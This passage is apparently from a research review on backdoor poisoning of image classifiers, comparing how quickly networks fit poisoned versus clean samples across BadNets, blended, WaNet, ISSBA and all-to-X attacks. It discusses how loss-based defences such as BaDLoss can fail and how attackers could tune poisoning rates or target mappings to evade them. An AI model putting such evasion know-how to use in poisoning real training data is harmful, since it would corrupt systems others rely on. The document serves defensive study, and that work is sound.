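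| ImageNet subset (WaNet without them) | 0.52% | 2.13% | 4.55% |

Without cover samples, WaNet gave results close to those of the blended attack. The comparison is confounded because Zhu and colleagues also used a stronger warp on the ImageNet subset, whose images are much larger.

### WaNet with and without control of training

Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet to run during training. Their procedure randomly leaves each image clean, applies the trigger warp or makes it a cover sample. If it does this anew in every epoch, the same image can appear in all three forms.

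Zhao and Wressnegger turned WaNet into a data-poisoning attack by running the procedure once and training on the resulting fixed dataset. *PSBD* (2024) also uses a fixed dataset, with two cover samples for each poisoned one.

A loss curve from one version can't stand in for a curve from the other, even though both give the same number of poisoned exposures per epoch at the same poisoning rate. With 5,000 poisoned images per epoch, 20 epochs give 100,000 exposures, which cover the same 5,000 photographs if the set is fixed and about 44,000 if it is chosen at random each time. With random choice, the network could hardly lower its loss by memorising individual poisoned images, but the extra variety might help it find the common warp sooner. There would also be no fixed poisoned samples whose loss an experimenter could follow through training.

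Networks do eventually learn to distinguish the trigger warp from a perturbed one. In Nguyen and Tran's CIFAR-10 experiment, the trained network assigned 99.55% of images with the trigger warp to the target class and correctly classified 93.55% of images with a perturbed warp.

### Which triggers end up among the lowest losses?

Other groups have run Li and colleagues' defence on more triggers, which gives another indirect measure of learning speed. The defence isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss after 20 epochs of modified training, then uses them to make the network unlearn the backdoor. If too few of the isolated samples are poisoned, the attack is likely to survive. The table shows attack success rates after the defence on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18.

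| Experiment | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended | Input-aware | WaNet | ISSBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | 10% | 0.70% | 31.49% | 94.21% | 19.93% | |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025 | 10% | 0.37% | 6.59% | 6.32% | 55.81% | |
| Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026 (mean of five runs) | 5% | 0.36% | 34.98% | 3.10% | 59.99% | 0.98% |

BadNets is the only attack that the defence removed almost completely in all three experiments. WaNet partly survived in each, but its 2026 average has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, so the defence must have worked well in some runs and failed in others. WaNet's remaining success rate also depended on the network. In the 2025 experiments, it was 55.81% with the ResNet-18 but only 4.14% with the much smaller WideResNet-16-1.

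The results differ most for the input-aware attack. Zhu and colleagues included cross-trigger samples in their data, whereas Zhao and Wressnegger mention them only as a setting for training the generator. If Zhao and Wressnegger's poisoned datasets contained none, these samples could explain much of the difference between 94% and 3%. Zhu and colleagues also cropped and flipped the images during training, which may have contributed.

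Even the triggers' ranking against the defence can reverse. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, the blended attack survived the defence 99.99% of the time in 2025 and WaNet 1.68%. In 2026, at half the poisoning rate, the blended attack survived 0% of the time and WaNet 94.82%. These figures also depend on how well the unlearning step works, so they don't show which trigger is learned faster.

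A different test in the 2026 paper by Zhao and Wressnegger gives better evidence that networks learn WaNet's trigger more slowly. For each sample, they added up the distance between the predicted probabilities and the label over many epochs, then trained a new network on the samples with the largest totals. A sample that the network fits early gets a small total. The new network's attack success rate was only 2% to 6% with the blended trigger but high with WaNet, so many of the warped samples must have had large errors for much of the training. Zhao and Wressnegger conclude that networks converge more slowly on the backdoor in stealthier attacks. When they selected samples by entropy instead, the selection contained fewer WaNet samples if they started the count after ten epochs of warm-up, as one would expect if the network learns the warp late.

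ISSBA looked more like a patch. Zhao and Wressnegger's full method keeps roughly the half of the dataset with the highest accumulated entropy. In five runs on CIFAR-10, that half contained almost none of the 2,500 ISSBA samples, compared with nearly 60 of the 2,500 WaNet samples. The method is designed to raise the entropy of samples that the network classifies with low confidence, so this result shows that ISSBA was easy to learn, but not at which epoch the network learned the trigger.

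### When the network learns its features without labels

The gap can reverse if the network learns its features from unlabelled images. Huang and colleagues trained most of the network this way, froze it, and trained only the final layers with labels. With BadNets at a 20% poisoning rate, poisoned samples tended to have higher loss than clean ones, because the frozen features placed a triggered frog image near other frog images.

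Zhao and Wressnegger tested the same procedure on more triggers in 2025, at a poisoning rate of 10%. They measured the share of poisoned samples that fell in the higher-loss half of the dataset. A share above 50% means poisoned samples tended to have higher losses than clean samples.

| Network and dataset | BadNets | Blended | Input-aware | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85% | 42% | 42% | 86% |
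| WideResNet-16-1, CIFAR-10 | 91% | 91% | 22% | 57% |
| ResNet-34, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 4% |

On CIFAR-10, the reversal held for BadNets and WaNet but not for the input-aware attack. That attack's patterns were probably conspicuous enough there for the network to represent them without labels, so the final layers could quickly link them to the target class. The choice of network can matter as much as the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the blended trigger's share was 91% with the WideResNet-16-1 and 42% with the ResNet-18. On GTSRB, the input-aware attack's share was 0.5% with the WideResNet-16-1 and 72% with the ResNet-18, so the reversal did occur for that attack in one case. On Tiny-ImageNet, nearly all the poisoned samples had low losses whatever the trigger, perhaps because clean images are much harder to classify with 200 classes.

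## How do poisoning rate, trigger strength and image cropping change the gap?

When a network trains with labels from the start, more poisoned samples or a stronger trigger usually make the poisoned loss fall faster. The main evidence comes from BackdoorBench, where Wu and colleagues trained a PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. BadNets was an exception, because the loss on its poisoned training samples fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the attack worked on test images. Wu and colleagues suspect that augmentation damaged the small trigger patch, and a calculation shows that random cropping could have done this.

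### More poison and stronger triggers

Wu and colleagues tested BadNets, a blended attack and the sinusoid attack. For the blended attack, they varied the poisoning rate at a blend ratio of 0.2, then varied the blend ratio at a poisoning rate of 10%. For the sinusoid attack, they varied the strength of the stripes, also at a 10% rate. In most runs, the poisoned loss fell much faster than the clean loss. It fell faster still at higher poisoning rates and with stronger triggers. The effect of poisoning rate agrees with Li and colleagues' BadNets curves at three rates.

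Wu and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' defence against the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. At a poisoning rate of 10%, all 500 of the low-loss samples the defence isolated were poisoned. At 5%, none were, although picking 500 samples at random would have given about 25 poisoned ones.

The make-up of the target class may explain part of that contrast. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, the target class is airplanes, and a 10% poisoning rate alters all of them. At 5%, half of the airplanes remain clean, and these are easier to recognise than the altered ones. The result may also vary between runs. In *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, Wu, Chen and colleagues repeated their 2022 experiments with five random seeds and found that the defence's accuracy in identifying poisoned samples was very unstable, especially at low poisoning rates.

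### Forgetting

Wu and colleagues compared how often forgetting events happened to poisoned and clean samples under the blended attack. They count a forgetting event when the network's prediction matches a training sample's label in one epoch but not in the next.

The network forgot poisoned samples less often as the poisoning rate or the blend ratio rose. When both were high enough, it forgot them less often than clean samples. In the 2022 supplement's counts for individual samples, poisoned samples often had more forgetting events than clean ones at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, and often had fewer at 5% and 10%. Clean-sample counts followed a similar exponential distribution in every run, so the difference between runs came mainly from the poisoned samples.

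One likely reason is that the network rarely trains on a poisoned sample at low rates. At 0.1%, CIFAR-10 has 50 poisoned images. With batches of 128, only about one update in eight includes a poisoned image, and the updates in between can undo what the network learned from it. At 10%, an average batch has about 13 poisoned images.

Forgetting counts are ambiguous without loss curves. A sample that the network never learns has no forgetting events, so a low count can mean either that the network learned the sample permanently or that it never learned it.

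### Gradients

A sample's gradient has one number for each weight in the network, which shows how the sample's loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Each update moves the weights against the average gradient of a batch. Wu and colleagues measured the size of the gradients and how well the samples in each group agreed. For the agreement, they used the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which for a single weight is

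GSNR = (mean gradient)² / (variance of the gradient across samples).

Suppose four poisoned samples have gradients of 1, 2, 2 and 3 on some weight. Their mean is 2 and their variance is 0.5, so the ratio of squared mean to variance is 8. If four clean samples have gradients of −3, −1, 3 and 5, their mean is 1 and their variance is 10, so the ratio is 0.1.

Under the blended attack, the ratio was much higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and blend ratio, especially in the early epochs. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the labels, since all the poisoned samples push the network towards the same class while the clean samples push it towards ten.

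The gradients of the poisoned samples were also much larger. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the poisoned images, which come from many classes but must all be classified as one. That explanation is less convincing because the 2022 supplement measures the length of a group's average gradient, which can be large because the individual gradients point in similar directions. In the example above, the clean gradients are larger individually, with an average size of 3 compared with 2, but they partly cancel out, so their mean is half as long as that of the poisoned samples. Wrong labels probably contribute too. Once a network starts to recognise frogs, a frog labelled "bird" has a high loss and a large gradient until the network learns the trigger.

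If r is the poisoning rate, the average gradient over the whole training set is

(1 − r) · clean average + r · poisoned average.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the average gradient of the poisoned samples has to be 9 times as long as that of the clean samples to contribute equally to the update, and at 0.1% it has to be 999 times as long. This is why poisoned samples are learned quickly only at higher rates, even though their gradients can be large and consistent at every rate. Wu and colleagues likewise note that the few poisoned samples in the 0.1% runs could not dominate the updates.

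At a 10% poisoning rate, poisoned samples apparently could have a large influence on the overall gradient. In 2022, Wu and colleagues compared gradient directions for BadNets, the blended attack, ISSBA, the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues, and a low-frequency attack, which spreads a smooth pattern over the image. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two gradients that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The poisoned gradient was much closer in direction to the gradient of the whole training set than to the clean gradient. Some of this is automatic, because the whole set includes the poisoned samples, but the size of the effect depends on their gradients. If the average poisoned gradient is 9 times as long as the average clean one and at right angles to it, a 10% share turns the overall gradient 45 degrees away from the clean one. The poisoned gradient then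 has a similarity of 0.71 to the overall gradient, compared with 0 to the clean gradient.

In a January 2024 version of the benchmark paper, Wu and colleagues note that poisoned samples had smaller gradients and signal-to-noise ratios when the poisoning rate was higher or the trigger was stronger. Those runs learned fastest, and gradients shrink once a network has fitted a sample. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the label's logit is p − 1, where p is the label's probability, so its magnitude falls from 0.9 at p = 0.1 to 0.01 at p = 0.99.

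### The BadNets exception

Wu and colleagues found cases where the poisoned training loss under BadNets was no lower than the clean loss. They suggest that image transformations during training cut off the patch, which kept the poisoned loss from falling.

Their other results fit this explanation. In the 2022 experiments at a 10% poisoning rate, Wu and colleagues measured loss on triggered test images, which normally get no random augmentation. This loss dropped quickly in the early epochs and settled at a low value for BadNets and the other four attacks, so the network learned the BadNets patch early, at least in that run. The blended and sinusoid triggers cover the whole image, so a slightly shifted crop leaves most of them in place. Li and colleagues used no augmentation, and their BadNets loss was close to zero after two epochs.

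The benchmark's published settings include a pure white 3 × 3 patch in the bottom right corner with no margin, a batch size of 128 and 100 training epochs, but no crop size. The calculation below therefore assumes a common CIFAR-10 recipe, which pads each 32 × 32 image with 4 pixels on every side and cuts a random 32 × 32 window from the resulting 40 × 40 image.

### How often a crop removes the patch

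The window can start at any of 9 horizontal positions, from 0 to 8, and any of 9 vertical positions, giving 81 equally likely crops. With columns numbered from 0, the patch occupies columns 33 to 35 of the padded image, and a window starting at position s covers columns s to s + 31.

- If s is 4 or more, all three columns of the patch are in the window. This is true of 5 positions.
- If s is 2 or 3, one or two columns are in the window.
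- If s is 0 or 1, none are.

The same holds for the rows, so the whole patch remains in 5 × 5 = 25 of the 81 crops. At least one of its pixels remains in 7 × 7 = 49 crops, which means the patch is partly visible in 24 and missing from the other 32, or 40%. Random horizontal flips, which are also common, move the patch to the other side but don't remove it.

These numbers depend heavily on where the patch is and how big it is.

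| Patch | Whole | Partly visible | Gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, flush with the corner | 25 | 24 | 32 |
| 3 × 3, one pixel in from both edges | 36 | 28 | 17 |
| 3 × 3, two pixels in | 49 | 32 | 0 |
| 3 × 3, four pixels in | 81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 × 5, flush with the corner | 25 | 56 | 0 |

Two laboratories could both report a small patch in the bottom right corner and get different loss curves because one left a two-pixel margin between the patch and the image edge. By comparison, a trigger that covers the whole image always keeps at least 28 of its 32 rows and 28 of its 32 columns after cropping, or 77% of its area.

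### What the lost patches do to the average

Without its patch, a poisoned frog is just a frog with the wrong label. Suppose the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.01 on such images, for a loss of 4.61, and has a loss of 0.05 whenever any part of the patch is visible. The average loss on poisoned frogs is then

(32/81) × 4.61 + (49/81) × 0.05 = 1.85,

even though the network has learned the trigger almost perfectly.

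The network could lower this average by being less certain about frogs in general, but only to a point. At a poisoning rate of 10%, about 500 of the 5,000 frogs have the patch and the label "bird". In a typical epoch, about 198 of them lose the patch. The network then sees roughly 4,698 frogs without a patch, of which 4.2% have the label "bird". If it can't tell these apart from the others, its best strategy is to give "bird" a probability of 0.042 on all of them, which means a loss of 3.17 on the mislabelled ones. Even with zero loss on every image where the patch is visible, the average over the poisoned frogs would be

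(32/81) × 3.17 = 1.25.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the same calculation gives 2.18, because mislabelled frogs make up a smaller share of the frogs without a patch. Cropping therefore makes a negative gap more likely at low poisoning rates, in addition to any effect of slower learning.

An average clean loss of 1.25 means the network typically gives the correct label a probability of only about 0.29. This network eventually classifies more than 93% of clean test images correctly, so its clean loss probably falls below 1.25 within the first few epochs. After that, the gap would be negative unless the network memorised individual mislabelled frogs from details other than the patch. The attack success rate could still be close to 100%, because the patch is always intact on uncropped test images.

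A loss-based defence could still find poisoned samples even if their average loss were high. In each epoch, about 3,000 of 5,000 poisoned images would keep at least part of the patch and could have very low losses, more than enough to fill the lowest 1% of losses. This may be why Li and colleagues' defence still worked against BadNets when Zhu and colleagues ran it with cropped and flipped training images.

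Cropping could have produced the BadNets result, but this evidence doesn't establish that it did. Wu and colleagues present it only as a possible reason. Computing the loss on the original, uncropped training images after each epoch would test this directly. If cropping is responsible, the loss on the uncropped poisoned images should fall about as early as the loss on triggered test images.

### Counting exposures

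At a lower poisoning rate, a network needs more epochs to reach the same number of exposures. The table lists the figures for CIFAR-10.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images | Epochs for 10,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 2 |
| 5% | 2,500 | 4 |
| 1% | 500 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 200 |

Suppose a network needs 10,000 exposures to learn a trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, it reaches that number after two epochs, when its loss on most clean images is still high, so the gap is large and positive. At 1%, it takes 20 epochs, and the clean loss may fall first. At 0.1%, the benchmark's 100 epochs would provide only half the exposures needed. Two experiments with the same trigger and network could therefore measure gaps of opposite sign if they used different poisoning rates.

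This may explain why studies disagree, but they have not shown that it does. Plotting loss against exposures instead of epochs would test it, because the poisoned curves for different rates should then roughly coincide. The curves could still differ, because 500 images seen 20 times each are easier to memorise than 5,000 images seen twice, and the learning rate may have changed by epoch 20. Cropping also lowers the number of useful exposures. With a 3 × 3 patch flush with the corner, only about 6,000 of 10,000 exposures would show any of the patch, and about 3,100 would show all of it.

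The clean-label result at a poisoning rate of 5% suggests that the number of exposures alone does not predict the gap. The defence isolates samples after 20 epochs, or 50,000 exposures at that rate, yet none of the 500 samples with the lowest loss were poisoned. In Li and colleagues' own experiment at 10%, the loss on clean-label poisoned samples was almost zero after 10,000 exposures. The comparison is inexact because the two experiments used different measures and networks.

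### What theory predicts

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, derive how poisoning rate and trigger strength trade off in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The data form two Gaussian clusters, one for each class. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a distance α in a fixed direction and gives those points the other class's label. The classifier is a single neuron,

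f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c,

where w, β and c are trained and u is a direction in the data to which the neuron responds.

Without the squared term, the model is linear, and the trigger strength needed for a given attack success rate grows as π^(−1/2) when π is small. With the squared term, and with u aligned to the trigger, it grows only as π^(−1/4). With 1/100 as many poisoned samples, an attacker would need a trigger 10 times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the model with the squared term. Seddik and Seddik found exponents close to these in simulations, including some with clusters matched to images of digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs.

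These results are about the fully trained model. Seddik and Seddik solve directly for the weights that minimise the loss, so their theory has no epochs and doesn't predict which samples a network fits first. But the linear version of their model does give a rough idea of speed if one works out the first step of gradient descent. Starting from weights of zero, with a learning rate η, that step gives

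w = η[(1 − π)μ − (πα/2)v],

where μ is the centre of the attacked class and v is the trigger's direction, with length 1. Adding the trigger to an input shifts it by αv. If v is at right angles to μ, this changes the output by −ηπα²/2, where negative outputs mean the target class. While training is still at an early stage, each step adds about the same amount, so the number of steps needed for a given effect is proportional to

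1/(πα²).

Under this rule, cutting the number of poisoned samples to a tenth requires ten times as many steps, so the number of exposures stays the same. Halving the trigger's strength, for example by lowering the blend ratio from 0.2 to 0.1, requires four times as many steps. Both effects match the direction of the curves that Wu and colleagues measured, but the exact factors may not carry over to deep networks, which also learn new features as they train. In the neuron with the squared term, the trigger's effect on the trained output grows as πα⁴ at low poisoning rates, so trigger strength could matter even more than the linear rule implies.

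## Which poisoned samples are learned no faster than clean ones, or more slowly?

Networks can be slow to fit dirty-label poisoned samples even when the trigger isn't cropped out. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) found that samples with a single altered pixel kept a higher loss than clean samples, while samples with a small patch had about the same loss. An attacker can also slow the learning of poisoned samples without changing the trigger, by making the target class depend on what the picture shows. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) did this with ten target classes in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, and the poisoned samples had a higher loss than the clean ones.

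### Seven attacks at low poisoning rates

Alex and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 using AdamW, with an initial learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128. After each epoch, they computed the loss of every training sample in a separate pass without augmentation, so every poisoned sample kept its whole trigger. They tested seven attacks individually, then combined all seven in one dataset, with at most one trigger per image.

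Five of the attacks are dirty-label, and each poisoned 1% of the training set, or 500 images:

- a checkerboard patch of four pixels in the corner
- a single pixel in the corner
- random noise over the whole image, with a blend ratio of 0.075
- a dimple pattern over the whole image, with a blend ratio of 0.025
- a frequency attack, which adds peaks to the image's discrete cosine transform (a description of the image as a sum of waves)

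The other two, the sinusoid and Narcissus, are clean-label attacks. Narcissus uses an optimised trigger and poisoned only 25 images.

Alex and colleagues say the poisoning rates range from 0.05% to 3%, although they list no attack on CIFAR-10 above 1%. The listed rates add up to 6.05%, but they report a total of about 8%. If one of the attacks listed at 1% actually used 3%, the total would be 8.05%.

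When Alex and colleagues ran each attack alone, its average loss curve differed from the clean one. Some poisoned samples had lower losses than clean samples, some had higher losses, and some switched between the two during training. With all seven attacks together, losses on the single-pixel samples stayed above the clean ones, losses on the patch samples followed them fairly closely, and losses on the frequency samples started higher and ended lower. Whether random-noise samples had higher or lower losses than clean ones depended on the poisoning rate. The researchers don't describe the curve for the dimple pattern.

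Cropping can't explain the single-pixel result, because it was obtained without cropping. Cropping may have lowered that attack's success rate, however, because Alex and colleagues cropped and flipped the images when they trained the final networks. A corner pixel would survive only 25 of the 81 possible crops.

### What happens when low-loss samples are removed

Alex and colleagues also removed part of the training set, trained a new network on the rest, and measured which attacks still worked. In an adapted version of Li and colleagues' defence, they removed the 15% of samples with the lowest loss after an initial training phase. Their own method, BaDLoss, is designed to detect both unusually high and unusually low losses. It measures how far each sample's sequence of losses over the first 30 epochs is from the most similar sequences among 250 images known to be clean, and removes the samples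 with the greatest distance.

The table shows attack success rates with all seven attacks in the dataset.

| Attack | Poisoned loss compared with clean | Nothing removed | Lowest-loss 15% removed | Most unusual 20% removed | Most unusual 40% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel | higher | 34.97% | 71.29% | 2.58% | 0.92% |
| Patch | about the same | 91.58% | 94.00% | 86.39% | 1.71% |
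| Frequency | higher, then lower | 99.98% | 14.92% | 2.36% | 1.52% |
| Random noise | depends on poisoning rate | 99.27% | 99.14% | 96.68% | 29.69% |
| Dimple pattern | not described | 96.74% | 99.90% | 98.82% | 4.29% |

Removing the lowest-loss samples stopped only the frequency attack, the one dirty-label attack whose samples are known to have ended with lower losses than the clean ones in this run. For each of the other four, many of the 500 poisoned samples must have had losses outside the lowest 15%. The figures are rough, because an attack can still work with a fraction of its samples and each figure seems to come from a single run. The single-pixel attack's success rate doubled after the removal, probably because of variation between runs. Alex and colleagues also give a second figure, 6.16%, for random noise in the last column.

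Removing fewer than 40% of the samples did not stop the patch attack, which is expected if its losses resembled clean losses. Removing 40% did stop it, so most of the patch samples' individual loss trajectories must have been somewhat unusual. Average losses can hide such differences. Suppose half of the clean samples have a loss of 0.1 in every epoch, the other half have a loss of 1.5, and every patch sample has a loss of 0.8. Both groups average 0.8, but each patch sample's loss differs from every clean sample's by 0.7.

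### A trigger the network never learned

The single-pixel attack did worse still on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. Alex and colleagues poisoned 4% of the images, about 1,570, and trained for 100 epochs without augmentation. The network therefore saw poisoned images about 157,000 times, far more than the 10,000 exposures after which Li and colleagues found near-zero loss for six attacks on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was 1.00%, lower than the 2.3% expected from random guessing among 43 classes. If the network lowered its loss on these samples, it must have memorised them.

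With five other attacks in the same dataset, the single-pixel attack succeeded 93.11% of the time. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, an earlier version of the study, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) suggest that the patch attack helped. Its patch was in the same corner as the single pixel, so the network may have learned to use that corner and then the pixel itself. The two attacks had different target classes, so the network still had to tell their triggers apart.

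Only one of the two networks learned the trigger, even though the pixel, the poisoning rate and the number of epochs were the same for both. This makes it hard to predict the loss gap from the number of exposures alone.

### Random noise can fall on either side

Samples with blended random noise were harder for the network to learn than clean samples at low poisoning rates, but easier at high rates. Alex and colleagues don't say at which rate the order changed. At some rate in between, the average curves for poisoned and clean samples should nearly coincide, and they warn that an attacker who found such a rate might get past their defence.

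Their noise was also faint. Wu and colleagues used a blend ratio of 0.2 for the blended attack and poisoned up to 10% of the images, compared with 0.075 and 1% here. In the linear model from the previous section, the number of early training steps needed is proportional to 1/(πα²), where π is the share of poisoned samples and α the trigger strength. The fainter, rarer noise would therefore need

10 × (0.2/0.075)² ≈ 71

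times as many steps. By the same rule, the dimple pattern at a blend ratio of 0.025 would need 640 times as many, which is hard to square with a success rate of 99.88% when it was the only attack.

Part of the answer may be that the same amount of change is more noticeable in some patterns than in others. Seddik and Seddik measure a trigger relative to how much the data naturally vary in the trigger's direction. In their linear model, attack success at low poisoning rates depends on

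πα²T²,

where T is the size of a trigger of strength 1 in units of that natural variation. If ordinary images vary by 0.1 along the trigger's direction, T is 10. If they vary by 1, T is 1, and the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same effect. Photographs rarely contain a regular grid of faint dimples, so the network may be able to pick one out at a very low blend ratio.

The blended triggers were also harder to learn than their success rates suggest. Alex and colleagues doubled the strength of these triggers on test images, to about 0.15 for the random noise. A network could respond to noise of that strength almost every time and still have a high loss on training images, where the noise was half as strong.

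### Loss spikes

When one dataset contained all seven attacks, the average training loss sometimes jumped and then came back down. On CIFAR-10, it jumped at epochs 2 and 21. In the 2024 version, Alex and colleagues attribute the instability to the larger number of cues the network can learn to classify from.

They ignore an epoch if its average loss is more than twice the average of the last three epochs they kept. If those three averages are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26, the cutoff is 0.56. Measuring the loss gap at a single epoch doesn't filter out such spikes. Li and colleagues isolate samples after 20 epochs, and in this run the loss spiked one epoch later.

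### Strongest features or outliers?

Alex and colleagues present their results as reconciling two views of backdoors. They read *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) as claiming that poisoned samples contain the strongest features in the data, which makes them easier to learn. They read *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) as claiming that poisoned samples are anomalies that conflict with natural features, which makes them harder to learn. But both views come from work on fully trained networks, and neither is a direct claim about how fast samples are learned.

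Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature's strength by how much one more example of it changes the trained network. Let g(k) be the average output on samples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other samples with it. The output here is the margin by which the network favours the sample's label. The strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If the average margin is 2.00 with 100 poisoned samples and 2.03 with 101, the trigger's strength at k = 100 is 0.03. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger in this sense than any other feature that appears in the same number of samples.

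One experiment added a small red square to 1% of CIFAR-10 images, changed their labels to the target class, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the dataset. The more poisoned images a network had trained on, the larger its margin on poisoned images it had not seen. Its margin on clean images didn't change.

In one experiment by Khaddaj and colleagues with a 5% poisoning rate, though, the strength was close to zero. Each random half of the data contained about 1,250 poisoned images, and adding more made no difference to the output. The attack worked well, cutting accuracy on triggered images to 12.92%. The networks had probably learned the trigger so thoroughly that further examples were redundant. When they trained on 30% of the data instead, with about 750 poisoned images, the strength was much higher. So strength as they define it can fall as the poisoning rate rises, while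 Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues found that networks learn faster at higher rates.

Khaddaj and colleagues also argue that a successful attack must have high strength somewhere, because the margin is low without poisoned samples and high with all of them. But if the margin rises by 10 over 500 samples, the strength only has to reach 0.02 at some point, and a natural feature could be stronger than that. They themselves stress that triggers resemble natural features. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", even though nobody poisoned its training data.

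Hayase and colleagues look for poisoned samples in a trained network's internal representation of the target class. A frog labelled "bird" should stand out from real birds there, but perhaps in a direction where birds vary little. Suppose clean birds have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, and poisoned samples are displaced by 5 along the second. A search along the direction of greatest variation would miss the poisoned samples. Hayase and colleagues therefore estimate the variation among clean samples and rescale the representation so that clean samples have the same spread in every direction, which leaves the poisoned samples 5 standard deviations from the centre.

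A poisoned frog image could be an outlier among the birds before the network has learned the trigger, because it looks like a frog, and its loss would then be high. It could also be an outlier afterwards, because the network has a separate feature for the trigger, and its loss would then be low. Being an outlier therefore doesn't determine whether a poisoned sample's loss is higher or lower than that of clean samples.

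In 2024, Alex and colleagues called both views "correct in context" and said that learning speed depends on the backdoor. In dirty-label attacks, the poisoned loss stays high until the network detects the trigger. If this happens in the first epoch or two, the poisoned curve lies below the clean one almost from the start. If it happens later, the curves cross, as they did for the frequency attack. If the network detects the trigger only unreliably, as seems to happen with the single pixel, the poisoned loss can stay above the clean loss.

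### One trigger, several target classes

All the attacks so far send every triggered image to one class. In an all-to-X attack, the attacker uses one trigger but divides the true classes into X groups and gives each group its own target class. When X equals the number of classes, a common choice is to label each triggered image as the next class:

new label = (y + 1) mod 10,

where y is the number of the true class and "mod 10" means that the count returns to 0 after 9. On CIFAR-10, a triggered airplane (class 0) gets the label "automobile" (1), a triggered frog (6) gets "horse" (7), and a triggered truck (9) gets "airplane" (0).

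Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a white 3 × 3 square on 5% of the images. They used 1, 2, 5, 8 or 10 target classes, with random mappings for 2, 5 and 8 and the mapping above for 10. The poisoned loss dropped rapidly in the early epochs only with one target class. The poisoned samples' advantage over clean ones faded as they added target classes, and with 10, the poisoned loss exceeded the clean loss.

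Wang and colleagues explain that the network has to recognise a triggered image's original class before it can choose the right output. Detecting the white square is enough when there is a single target class, but with ten, the square shows only that the label has been shifted, not which label is right. If a network could detect only the square, its lowest possible average loss would be as follows, assuming groups of equal or nearly equal size.

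| Target classes | Lowest loss from the trigger alone |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.61 |
| 8 | about 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.30 |

To get below these values, the network has to use the picture's content. Suppose it gives a clean frog image a 0.5 probability of being a frog and 0.4 of being a bird, cat or deer. Its clean loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Suppose also that when the trigger is added, the network always detects it and applies the attacker's mapping perfectly.

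- With one target class, the loss is 0.
- With two, if birds, cats, deer and frogs are all in the same group, the network only has to recognise the group. Its probability is at least 0.9, so the loss is at most 0.105.
- With ten, the network has to identify the frog. The probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for the clean image.

So with ten target classes, even a perfect trigger detector could at best make the poisoned loss equal to the clean loss, unless the network memorised individual poisoned images. The poisoned loss would be higher whenever the network missed the trigger or applied the wrong shift.

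The shift is also harder to compute. With one target class, the trigger can add a large amount to that class's score, whatever the image shows. No fixed set of additions can move every class to the next one. Automobiles would need a larger addition than airplanes, birds a larger one than automobiles, and so on up to trucks, but airplanes would then need a larger one than trucks, which is impossible. The trigger's effect must therefore depend on the image's class, and the network has fewer examples of each case to learn from. At a 5% poisoning rate, there are about 250 poisoned images of each true class per epoch, whereas with one target the network can learn the same rule from all 2,500.

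Attack success rates support this explanation. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time with one target class, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. Wang and colleagues also compared 200 random ways of dividing the classes between two targets. The attack tended to work better when each group contained similar classes, such as cats and dogs (correlation 0.51). Similar classes are easier to recognise as a group, so the network needs less information about each picture.

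The slower learning also shows in the results of Zhu and colleagues' defence from *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, which picks out samples the network is already confident about after a few epochs. When Wang and colleagues ran it at a 5% poisoning rate, the attack success rate afterwards was 0.7% with one target class, 4.6% with two, 58.9% with five and about 85% with eight or ten.

Results from Li and colleagues' defence are less consistent. The defence relies on poisoned samples having low loss, so it should fail when there are many target classes. With ten target classes, 44.1% of attacks still succeeded after the defence at a poisoning rate of 0.6%, but only 2.3% did at 0.2%. At the lower rate, only 100 images are poisoned and the backdoor is weak even before the defence, so the unlearning step may erase it even if the defence has isolated the wrong samples.

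Using several target classes may not be enough to stop a network from learning poisoned samples faster than clean ones if each class has its own trigger. Wang and colleagues compared separate triggers with a single trigger shared by all the target classes, using a defence that tests how stable a network's predictions are when its internal signals are amplified. With ten target classes, the single-trigger attack still succeeded 72.5% of the time after the defence. When each class had its own version of the patch, the success rate stayed below 40% for every number of targets they tried. They didn't publish loss curves for the separate triggers, but each of those triggers determines the label by itself, so the network can learn it without recognising the picture.

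## What happens when poisoned samples keep their correct labels?

In a clean-label attack, the image matches its label, so the loss on a poisoned sample can fall whether or not the network learns the trigger. Li and colleagues found in 2021 that loss fell faster on clean-label poisoned samples than on clean ones, but in 2025 Alex and colleagues found that samples poisoned by the Narcissus attack had a higher loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. The two experiments poisoned very different shares of the target class, and neither compared the poisoned samples with clean samples from that class alone.

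### Two ways to fit the same label

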